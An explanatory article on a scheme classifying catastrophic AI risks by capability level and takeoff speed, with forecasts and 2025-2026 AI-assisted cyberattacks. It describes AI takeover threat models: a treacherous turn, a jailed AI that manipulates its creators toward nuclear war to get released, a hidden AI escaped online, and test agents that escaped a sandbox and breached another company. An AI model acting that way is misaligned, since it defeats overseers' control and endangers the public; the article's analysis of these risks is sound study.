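# Classifying Catastrophic AI Risks by Capability Level and Takeoff Speed

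## Catastrophic risk, capability and takeoff

A classification of catastrophic AI risks by capability level sorts possible disasters by how capable the artificial intelligence (AI) is when the disaster happens. Capability level means how well, and over how wide a range of tasks, an AI system performs. The idea behind such a scheme is that weak and strong systems are dangerous in different ways. A program that can only find flaws in software does serious harm when somebody aims it at a hospital or a power grid. A system that can outplan governments might do harm that nobody ordered. Schemes of this kind often consider takeoff as well, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, since a passage of days leaves people much less room to react than a passage of years. (Authors disagree about where "fast" ends and "slow" begins.)

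Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sets out the best-known scheme, which runs from narrow through young to mature AI. The scheme is based on a view of AI development that dates back to 1965.

### What a classification is for

In 2018, public debate about AI risk centered on unemployment and the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined superintelligent machine that destroys humanity in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. Turchin and Denkenberger wanted to cover the risks between these two extremes. They argued for classifying them partly on statistical grounds, because anyone who wants to assign probabilities to possible futures must first list them, and a disaster missing from the list gets no probability. They also describe some risks as "orphaned", meaning that earlier writers raised them and later ones dropped them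 because fashions changed or rival groups of researchers fell out. A grid makes such gaps easier to see. The cases they thought neglected included computer viruses equipped with narrow AI, wars between AI systems, and the possibility that a very advanced AI on which everyone depends stops working.

A second use is to match defences to dangers. To do this, Turchin and Denkenberger classify failures by both the AI's capability and the source of the failure: a careless programmer, a terrorist, a company chasing profit, the AI itself, or several parties interacting. Their example is the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car whose safety driver was not watching the road. Such accidents usually combine failures at many levels, from missing regulation to operator error, but most have one main contributor, and prevention should concentrate on that. In the Uber case, they would improve the car's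 ability to recognise pedestrians. In an arms race, by contrast, each competitor may be acting sensibly on its own terms, so restraining any one of them achieves little, and only rules that bind them all will help.

Classifying risks by capability can also give a rough idea of how long there is to prepare. More capable AI generally comes later, so a danger that requires very capable AI leaves more time than one that existing systems already pose. The estimate is only as reliable as this correlation between capability and time, and it fails if AI moves from one capability level to the next very quickly.

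Turchin and Denkenberger listed several dozen scenarios but left the relative probability of each risk to future work. They thought it likely that the list omitted some of the most serious dangers.

### Global catastrophe and existential risk

Turchin and Denkenberger define a global catastrophe as an event that ends in human extinction or the end of civilisation. They set aside lesser harms such as unemployment and self-driving car accidents, as well as "s-risks" (outcomes that involve suffering on an astronomical scale) and the broader class of existential risks.

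Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), paraphrases the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk: an existential catastrophe permanently extinguishes intelligent life that began on Earth, or destroys part of its potential. Such a catastrophe need not kill anyone. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if the population stayed healthy and civilisation continued in some form.

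Other authors set the threshold differently. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, covers risks whose moral significance equals or exceeds that of human extinction. A 2023 overview by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, uses a much lower threshold. The Decoder's *The four categories of catastrophic AI risks* describes the overview's subject as risks that could cause large-scale harm.

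The choice of threshold affects how a risk is classified. Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus that kills fifty million people. By the lower standard this is plainly a catastrophe, and a fairly modest AI system might be enough to cause it. By Turchin and Denkenberger's standard it is a global catastrophe only if civilisation also collapses. Two authors can therefore agree about everything a system could do and still disagree about whether AI of that level poses catastrophic risk.

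### Capability, goals and power

Narrow AI usually means AI that performs well in one domain, such as a chess program, and general AI means AI that performs well across many. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes human-like general intelligence as common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. Turchin and Denkenberger instead define narrow AI as AI that does not improve itself, however good it is at particular tasks.

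Superintelligence is further up the capability scale. Burden quotes Bostrom's early definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A machine that surpassed the best physicists, programmers and diplomats at their own work would meet this definition, whatever it was made of, but one that could only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster.

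Self-improvement means AI doing research or engineering that makes AI more capable, with or without human help. An AI system that finds a faster way to train its successor is self-improving, even if human engineers check the result and run the training.

None of these terms describes a system's goals. Yudkowsky, an American writer who founded one of the first institutes devoted to the safety of advanced AI, used the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of inferring what will happen from what an AI is capable of. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that does not mean the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. Similarly, an AI's ability to wipe out humanity does not show that it would do so.

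The missing element is motive, and a good match of motives is called alignment. Burden calls an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An aligned AI could therefore still be very dangerous, for example if it were perfectly aligned with a doomsday cult. The standard example of failure is Bostrom's paperclip story, in which a superintelligent system is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and keeps its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Telling it to stop after one million paperclips does not obviously help, because it can never be completely certain of its count and so has a reason to keep counting forever, with all the resources it can get.

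The story assumes a system with agency, one that selects its own actions to reach goals. Yudkowsky prefers the more general idea of an optimisation process, which steers the future towards a small set of outcomes. A passenger being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict the turns, but can predict where the car will end up. Similarly, observers of an agent far more capable than themselves could predict the outcome it would reach but not the actions it would take. By contrast, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions has little or no agency, though Turchin and Denkenberger think such systems could acquire some.

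Two claims connect capability to danger. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so there is no reason to expect a more intelligent machine to be kinder. The second claim, instrumental convergence, is one Burden traces to the researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things along the way: their own survival, more resources, protection of their goals from change, and improvement of their own abilities. If both claims hold, greater capability makes a misaligned system more dangerous even if its goals stay the same. Burden notes a weakness in this reasoning, which assumes that advanced AI maximises expected value. Humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously do so.

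The singleton is at the top of the scale. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no rival could threaten could all be singletons. Bostrom thought that a good singleton could end arms races and solve other problems of global coordination. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and no neighbouring state is left to invade it, take in its refugees or set a better example.

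### The intelligence explosion

The older picture begins with I. J. Good, a mathematician who was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

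Good's central argument is that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, and since people designed it, it could design something better than itself. Its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

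This establishes at most that each machine is better than the one before, not how much better it is or how long it takes to build. If the gains shrink quickly enough from one generation to the next, capability levels off and there is no intelligence explosion.

The idea remained speculative for decades. The writer Vernor Vinge wrote about it in 1993 as the "singularity" and mentioned human extinction as a possible consequence. Burden recounts that the astronomer Martin Rees placed such predictions at or beyond the "visionary fringe".

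Yudkowsky gave reasons for expecting the process to be fast. He argued that the whole human range, from the village idiot to Einstein, is a small dot on a scale of intelligence that starts with the amoeba, so an AI climbing that scale might cross it quickly. Humans learn and pass on discoveries, but their brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own cognitive machinery would also become better at rewriting it. The chapter compares this with criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Progress might look slow until the threshold, and then jump. The first system to cross it could settle the outcome for everybody, much as *Homo sapiens* came to dominate the planet by getting there slightly ahead of its relatives. Yudkowsky admitted that no confirmed theory allowed a calculation here, and offered the sharp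 jump as his opinion of what was most likely.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) describe two opposing effects on the speed of AI progress. Each advance makes AI better at finding further advances, but the easiest advances come first, so later ones take more work. They expected the first effect to be stronger, partly because of hardware. If software rather than hardware was the obstacle to powerful AI, then by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be more than enough computers to run many fast copies of it.

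In a 2014 book, Bostrom brought these ideas to a much wider public. He compared AI progress to a train that might not even slow down at "Humanville Station". In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) identifies two steps in its argument. At a "crossover point", the AI replaces its developers as the main source of its further improvement. After that, one project might get so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were.

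Turchin and Denkenberger take their baseline scenario from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In it, AI grows steadily more powerful until one system reaches the threshold of self-improvement, soon outperforms all others by many orders of magnitude and becomes a singleton. They also allow for other scenarios, depending on how many AI systems there are, how much these systems cooperate and how fast they improve. For example, an AI might reach global power by working with a large nation-state.

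Brundage reports three early critics of the baseline. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world. He argued that intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks with the help of many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, questioned the crossover point because she found surprisingly little evidence that more effort, measured by funding, reliably brings faster technological progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may also face. Hanson's objection counts against a singleton but doesn't rule out rapid progress by many systems together. Bengio's, if correct, would stop the intelligence explosion itself.

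These texts were written before the systems they discuss existed. Bostrom thought human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and in 2023 Burden still described language models as inconsistent in their reasoning and not much use for practical tasks. By late 2026 the leading models write software, prove new mathematical theorems and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing in an isolated software environment had reached the internet and broken into another company, Hugging Face. AI also does a growing part of AI research, so the feedback loop that Good described has begun, with human help. This does not mean an explosion will follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth heading towards infinity within a finite time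 is harder to reach than recent economic models had suggested, though growth can still be faster than exponential without it.

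## The scheme of narrow, young and mature AI

Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme began as a chart of AI failures. Alexey Turchin, who writes on human extinction and life extension, presented it in June 2015 at a Moscow meetup of the online forum LessWrong. He also posted it on the forum as *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels* (2015), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The chart arranged routes to human extinction by whether they happen before an AI starts to improve itself, during its takeoff, or after it has taken over the world. It also covered advanced AI that stops working. Most of the entries came from Yudkowsky's chapter, Bostrom's book and two blogs, and Turchin called the chart a draft.

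The post argues that the level matters. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested that an AI would probably acquire bad goals before it was clever enough to hide them, giving people a short time to notice and switch it off. Turchin objected that many goals are harmless on a small scale. A thousand paperclips are useful, a trillion are useless, and trying to make 10<sup>30</sup> would threaten human existence. An AI with such a goal might never show a change of motive, because only its power would change.

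Turchin developed the chart into a paper with David Denkenberger, which *AI & Society* published online in May 2018 and in print in 2020. The paper kept the division by level and added a second axis for who or what causes the catastrophe. It also gave more attention to narrow AI. In 2015 Turchin thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction before it could improve itself, but in 2018 he and Denkenberger found it "especially worrying" that other researchers neglected viruses equipped with narrow AI.

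The paper's strict definition of a global catastrophe excludes unemployment, car accidents, extreme suffering, lesser losses of human potential, "mind crime" (pain inside a computer simulation), the distortion of human values and harm to alien civilisations. Some of these subjects still appear later in the paper, which describes an AI built to torture people and another that confines humanity to Earth but otherwise leaves life much as it is. Unemployment even has its own cell in the table. Its inclusion makes sense as a step towards something worse, since the paper also describes people losing their place in the economy and dwindling to an "endangered species" in about a century.

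### Levels and sublevels

The scheme has three levels and eight sublevels. Narrow AI includes the systems of 2018, which played games and drove cars, and the "robotic brains" that Turchin and Denkenberger expected soon. These would have some command of language and would run self-driving cars, military drones and home robots.

Young AI can already improve itself and is more capable than most humans, but it is not yet superintelligent. It starts as seed AI, which takes the first steps of self-improvement, probably with help from its creators. The treacherous turn follows, when an AI that cooperated while it was weak begins to act against its creators. A jailed AI has turned against them but is still under their control. A hidden AI has escaped onto the internet but does not yet have enough power to take over the Earth. An AI might skip some of these stages. Turchin and Denkenberger present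 young AI as the new element in their scheme and stress that an AI at this level has to fight for its survival.

The first stage of mature AI is the singleton, an AI that has taken over the Earth and has no rival. A much later stage is galactic AI, which has spread into space.

The scheme uses a different criterion at each boundary. Self-improvement separates narrow from young AI, and control of the world separates young from mature AI. Within the young level, the sublevels mostly describe the AI's situation. A jailed AI and a hidden AI could be equally intelligent and differ only in that the hidden one has escaped. The scheme therefore has no place for a superintelligent AI that has not taken power, which is too capable to be young and not powerful enough to be mature. Yet Turchin and Denkenberger describe such a system, an AI that works with its owners until it is a full-grown superintelligence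 and only then turns on them.

### Whose agency causes the catastrophe

The second axis builds on a distinction between "errors" and "terrors" drawn by Torres, a writer on existential risk. Terrors are the work of people who want to kill everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger add people who "rationally" accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, such as a scientist whose dangerous experiment would bring fame if it succeeded. They put "rationally" in quotation marks because such people ignore how many others are taking similar risks. If a hundred laboratories each ran an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent.

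The first three columns of the table cover these kinds of human agency. A fourth covers the AI's own errors and bugs. Three more concern the relationship between an AI and humans: the AI may have goals that conflict with human values, it may misread the values it was meant to serve, or it may faithfully serve malevolent people. Another column covers interaction between several agents, as in an arms race. The last two cover cases without agency. One is for tools and question-answering oracles, and the other, "AI non-existence", is for disasters that a suitable AI could have prevented.

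The full table has eight rows and ten columns. The version below keeps every entry but merges the human columns, the relationship columns and the columns without agency. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough for whoever holds it to take complete control of the world, and ransomware is malicious software that locks data so that attackers can demand payment.

| Sublevel | Human error, malice or risk-taking | AI's own errors | Relationship between AI and humans | Several agents | No agency |
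|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: current systems | Accident in critical infrastructure; AI in dangerous biotechnology; decisive strategic advantage | | | Unemployment | AI helps develop other weapons of mass destruction |
| Narrow: robotic brains | Wrong command to a robot army; swarms of killer drones; early adoption of untested AI | Self-improving ransomware | | Economy that no longer needs humans | Superaddictive drug; no control over other catastrophic risks |
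| Young: human-level AI | | | | Robots replace humans | Simulations without feelings replace humans |
| Young: treacherous turn | | | AI kills humans to dominate the world; doomsday weapon for blackmail | | |
| Young: jailed AI | | | AI causes a catastrophe in order to escape | | |
| Young: hidden AI | | | AI uses human atoms as material | | |
| Mature: singleton | | AI halts | Paperclip maximiser; smile maximiser; evil AI | Cold war between two AIs | AI ignores humanity |
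| Mature: galactic AI | | Late-stage philosophical problems | | Attack by alien AI | |

The scheme places a scenario in a row by how powerful the AI is, and then in a column by who or what is responsible. Suppose a terrorist uses an existing AI program to help design several dangerous viruses and releases them together. This scenario belongs in the row for current narrow AI because the program is already available and does not improve itself. It belongs in the column for human terror because the terrorist intends to kill people, while the program has no goals of its own.

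A self-improving AI might turn against its creators while they still keep it on an isolated computer with a text-only link. It could give them advice that leads to a nuclear war, expecting them to release it to help them fight. This is a young AI, and it belongs in the jailed row because it has turned against its creators but not escaped. Its column is non-aligned AI, since it acts on its own goals against human interests.

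The smile maximiser is a superintelligent AI that already rules the world without a rival, so it belongs in the singleton row. Its makers wanted it to increase human happiness and told it to measure success by counting smiles, so it covers the universe with printed smiling faces. It is classed as wrongly aligned AI because its makers tried to give it a benevolent goal, whereas the paperclip maximiser is classed as non-aligned AI.

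### What an empty cell means

Only 26 of the 80 cells in the table have an entry. Entries fill 12 of the 20 cells for narrow AI and 8 of the 20 for mature AI, but only 6 of the 40 for young AI. It is odd that young AI has so few, because Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that the danger peaks in that period, between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs reach global power.

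A cell might be empty because the combination is impossible, because it has no famous example, or because nobody has thought about it. The table's caption describes its entries as "iconic examples", which suggests that many empty cells simply lack a famous one. Some combinations do seem nearly impossible, such as a disaster that results from both the presence of a hidden AI and the non-existence of AI.

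Other empty cells are also easy to fill. The cell for "rational" risk-taking with human-level AI is empty, but a company might let such an AI improve itself before the safety work was finished, in order to beat a competitor. Elsewhere in the paper, Turchin and Denkenberger describe developers who launch an unready system because a rival has launched one. A careless operator could also let a jailed AI escape, which would be human error at the young level.

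Turchin had already written in *AGI Safety Solutions Map* (2015), a companion to the chart of failures, that any systematisation creates gaps, or "free cells", for which people can invent new solutions. The same method works for finding new dangers. But it means that the number of entries at a level reflects how much people have written about it, not how dangerous it is.

### The argument and its premises

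The argument has three premises: more powerful AI comes later, identifying the agent responsible for a catastrophe shows where to aim prevention, and different types of catastrophe dominate at each capability level. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single safety method can cover every risk.

The link between power and time holds reasonably well for the world's most advanced system, which tends to become more capable every year. It is much weaker for the dangers, because old kinds of AI do not disappear when new ones arrive. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an attack by a narrow-AI virus would do more damage the later it came, since there would be more robots and other connected machines to infect. The worst narrow-AI catastrophe might therefore come after the first young AI. A risk's level indicates roughly when it could first occur, but gives little indication of when it is most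 likely or when it ends.

The claim about agency and prevention works well for arms races, where rules have to bind all the competitors, but less well for the paper's own example of the Uber crash. Turchin and Denkenberger list the crash as human error, but their remedy is a change to the car's software. Similarly, the agent in the biohacker example is a terrorist, but one precaution they mention is protecting virus-printing equipment from unauthorised access. The easiest place to intervene is therefore not always with the responsible agent. This is especially clear for non-aligned AI, where the AI causes the harm but only its developers can prevent it. The paper accordingly blames safety researchers, or an organisation that did too little safety research.

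The table partly supports the claim that separate catastrophes dominate at each level. All six entries in the human columns are at the narrow level, while non-aligned AI appears only from the treacherous turn onwards. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, however. Narrow AI depends mainly on humans, so humans will usually be responsible for what it does, and a treacherous turn is by definition a rebellion. Who starts the catastrophe and why changes most from one level to the next, and the means of destruction change much less. Engineered viruses appear with the biohacker, with a young AI in hiding and in wars between AIs, and either a faulty command system or an AI trying to escape can start a nuclear war.

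"Dominate" is also a claim about likelihood, but the paper doesn't estimate the probability of any scenario. Its only comparison is the judgement that risk peaks during the young stage and then declines, based on the view that late-stage halting is improbable. Other researchers have since collected estimates, but for much broader categories, so they don't show how the risk divides among the cells. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. That much harm is far short of the end of civilisation. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 70 per cent. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), between 38 and 51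 per cent of the AI researchers who responded, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Two scenarios that require different defences are enough to show that no single method can protect against every risk, and the paper has many such pairs. Perfect alignment would not stop a terrorist whose AI did exactly as it was told. The column for AI non-existence is relevant to a permanent ban on advanced AI. Turchin and Denkenberger believe that humanity may be unable to control dangerous biotechnology without some form of superintelligence, so a ban would leave that risk in place. Readers who doubt this belief will find the case against a ban weaker.

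Still, the conclusion that "no single method covers everything" gives little help with priorities, because the table doesn't show how the total risk is distributed among its 80 cells. A method that dealt with only one cell would be very valuable if that cell held 95 per cent of the risk, but would achieve almost nothing if the risk were spread evenly.

### Inconsistencies

The most important inconsistency is in the border between narrow and young AI. In the timeline, young AI begins with seed AI, but the corresponding row of the table is "human-level AI". A seed AI has started to improve itself, while a human-level AI performs as well as a person and may not improve itself at all. Turchin and Denkenberger connect the two by supposing that seed AI will probably have about human-level intelligence, but their chapter on narrow AI also includes human-level AI that does not improve itself.

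One of their examples is "prosaic AI", researcher Paul Christiano's term for advanced AI built from existing techniques, mainly neural networks. They expected it to have limited ability to improve itself but thought it could still be dangerous as a weapon. A system that could do most human work would therefore count as narrow under the definition and young under the table. This inconsistency matters when classifying the systems of 2026, which have general abilities and help with AI research under human direction.

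The paper lists the ransomware scenario under narrow AI, although the same chapter states that narrow AI cannot improve itself. In this scenario, a virus collects ransoms and uses the money to pay people to spread it and add new capabilities, which is why the paper calls it self-improving. The human help does not resolve the contradiction, because seed AI probably has human help too.

Other entries are in odd places. The singleton row contains a cold war between two AIs, but a singleton by definition has no rival. The column for AI non-existence includes an AI that ignores humanity, even though that AI exists. The table assigns the doomsday weapon to an AI that serves malevolent humans, but in the text a young AI uses it to win power for itself. The use of human atoms as raw material is attributed to hidden AI in the table but to the singleton in the text. These slips make the table unreliable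 as a count of risks by level or by cause, because moving a few entries would noticeably change the totals, but they don't make any scenario less plausible.

### The dates

Turchin and Denkenberger attached dates to three of the sublevels, though they did not try to predict exactly when each risk would arrive. Robotic brains could appear as early as 2024, human-level AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2061, and their table lists 2100 for the singleton. For the first two dates they cite *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 people in mid-2016 who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within 45 years, or by 2061.

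The dates fit the scheme poorly. The survey's 2024 forecast is for machine translation. The survey includes no question about robotic brains and gives no date for a singleton, and the paper names no other source for 2100. Turchin and Denkenberger also report that about 10 per cent of researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2023. Grace and colleagues found a 10 per cent chance within nine years, or by 2025, averaged over all respondents, which is very different from a tenth of researchers being sure of an early date.

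Even the 2061 date refers to something more advanced than seed AI. Survey respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much higher standard than being somewhat above human level. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. The 50 per cent date moved from 45 years away to 122 when Grace and colleagues asked the logically similar question of when machines could take over every occupation.

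The survey also gives little support to the fast takeoff in the paper's baseline scenario. The median respondent saw only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching the survey's standard. The gap between 2061 and 2100 is also hard to reconcile with the baseline, in which an AI passes through the later young stages in weeks to years.

A repeat of the survey in 2022 gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060, almost unchanged from before, but a year later Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and the date moved forward to 2047. These surveys have known weaknesses. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50 per cent date 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario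 Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that the samples may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave similar dates for a lower standard. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

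Some forecasters expect much faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human team without AI. Their main evidence was an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters wrote the update quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusion.

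The evidence so far favours the earlier dates. AI's language skills went well beyond what the paper expected of a robotic brain, and they developed faster in software than in household robots. In 2016 the surveyed researchers did not expect AI to do publishable research in pure mathematics until about 2059. Leading models were already proving new theorems in 2026, although the survey's milestone also required them to choose which theorems to prove. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all underestimated progress, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

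This shortens the time available to prepare for the risks of young AI. In 2018, a reader who took 2061 as the date for human-level AI would have had 43 years. The 2026 panel's median leaves 24 years, and the forecast by Lifland and colleagues leaves about one.

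## Narrow AI and catastrophes without self-improvement

Because the scheme defines narrow AI only by its lack of self-improvement, the lowest level covers chess programs, military drones and language models that write code for criminals. These systems do not make themselves more dangerous, so the harm each can do depends on who uses it and which machines it can access.

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that methods for controlling superintelligent AI would probably not work for narrow AI, because it depends mainly on humans. A drone that kills exactly the people its operator selected has no wrong goal for researchers to correct. Protection has to come from other measures, such as limits on who can buy the drone or better security on the computers that control it.

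This conclusion is too sweeping for the language models of 2026. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, a form of alignment that hinders malicious users. But this safeguard is much weaker when people run a model on their own computers, because the developer cannot cut off their access. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman writes that several companies have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with cyber abilities only a few months behind those of the best models.

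The danger can also come from an AI system itself rather than a human user. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system ran the July 2026 break-in at the company from start to finish.

### Adaptive malicious software

An ordinary computer virus usually exploits a particular flaw in a particular kind of machine. It stops spreading when it runs out of vulnerable machines or when their owners repair them. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a virus with enough AI to adapt itself to many kinds of hardware and to write messages that persuade people to install it. It would not need general intelligence for either task. For example, a program that had read somebody's email could imitate a colleague sending a new draft of an article.

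The damage would depend on how many machines the virus infected and how powerful they were. Infecting a few nuclear control systems might be enough for a global catastrophe, whereas an enormous number of household robots would have to attack people. The virus could also do harm indirectly by disabling the computers that run power stations, transport and food production. These once ran without computers but increasingly cannot, so a long failure would leave people without heating, food and medicine. The paper compares civilisation to a multicellular organism, in which a very small intervention can kill every cell. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because communities depend less on each other than cells do. A farming village, for example, can survive the loss of its capital city.

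Turchin and Denkenberger concede that a virus confined to one domain, such as cars or home electronics, would probably not cause extinction. Extinction would require either many viruses striking together or a single virus that affected almost every computerised system and was designed for maximum damage. The attack would also have to be a surprise, because if such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems.

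To end civilisation, a failure would also have to outlast food stocks and continue despite efforts to restart the power grid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded flights, cancelled operations and stopped bank transactions, at a cost of more than $5 billion. It hit several industries at once, but the affected systems came back into service.

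### AI in cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026

Part of this prediction has come true. In November 2025 Google reported the first malicious programs it had seen that use a language model while running to write new instructions and disguise their own code. It described the technique as "still nascent". *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reported that the Google team behind that report had since found a criminal exploiting a previously unknown flaw with an attack that the team believed AI had helped develop.

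The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, the AI model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score, so the people who got the most dangerous help were not always experts.

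Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds had the model write or refine malicious software, but only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had broken into. An adaptive virus would have to do this repeatedly and without help. The highest-scoring case was a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent scanned targets, broke into systems and collected data from governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. A human still set the strategy and directed the final removal of the data.

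The sample is limited to people whom one company caught and whose activities it could describe in detail, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. A medium score is also a modest standard. In a post on Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, the blogger jcmunera notes that fewer than 1 per cent of 793 attackers in a closely related Anthropic data set were rated high or critical risk.

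Industry surveys also suggest that attackers are using AI more. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) cites a finding by IBM, which sells security products, that attackers used AI in one in four data breaches over the past year, 56 per cent more than in its 2025 figures. The average breach cost $6 million. Verdict cites Verizon's finding that 31 per cent of breaches began with software flaws, which overtook stolen passwords and other credentials as the starting point for the first time in almost 20 years. This is consistent with AI making flaws easier to find, but it does not show that AI caused the change. These surveys measure stolen data and money, and even thousands of such breaches a year would burden the economy without threatening its existence.

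### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The recent case that came closest to a flaw exposing computers everywhere involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, reports that researchers noticed several bugs in 2024 but left them unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, found a way to exploit them that would let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in.

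Calif found the first flaw in August with a publicly available OpenAI model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. A Google team, also using AI, found the flaws independently some weeks later. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline before the fixes came out on 21 October. Calif was cautious about the AI's role and considered its own knowledge of PHP's history more important than the choice of model.

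Attackers began trying at once. A day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts and Japanese banks had gone offline, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful break-in, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. More than 41 million PHP services on the internet were still running affected versions, and about 1 million were running a repaired one. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, explains that the exposed machines came to little harm because most of the attack programs in circulation worked only under laboratory conditions. A standard protection makes the layout of a computer's memory hard to predict, which stopped these programs from working elsewhere.

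*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that by 29 October one security firm had counted at least six successful attacks, and another, Dream, had reported 24 compromised firewalls. Dream attributed its cases to a Chinese group that had started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240. The group had tailored its attack to one type of firewall, and on 22 of the 24 it only left itself a way back in. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, from which the group stole account credentials. Dream also found traces of American and Chinese AI tools.

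The case supports one part of the narrow-AI argument, because AI that anyone could use helped turn old bugs, which experts had dismissed, into a threat to most of the web. But about thirty break-ins were reported, and Whittaker judged that a wave of mass hacking had been "largely averted". In December, Irei (2026) still asked in the headline of *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". A global catastrophe would have required an attack that worked on nearly every machine without tailoring, spread before a fix was available and was meant to destroy rather than spy. The attack would also have had to reach the equipment that keeps people alive, which web servers usually don't control.

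People disagree about whether such AI will help attackers or defenders more. Brockman, whose company sells these models, expects it to favour defenders, because models that find flaws can also repair them and can even prove mathematically that some software is secure. Grey and Segerie lean towards attackers, who need only one weakness, and note that many organisations neglect even basic security. In the PHP case the defenders found the flaws first, which supports Brockman's view. However, a repair protects a service only once it is installed, as the 41 million unrepaired services show.

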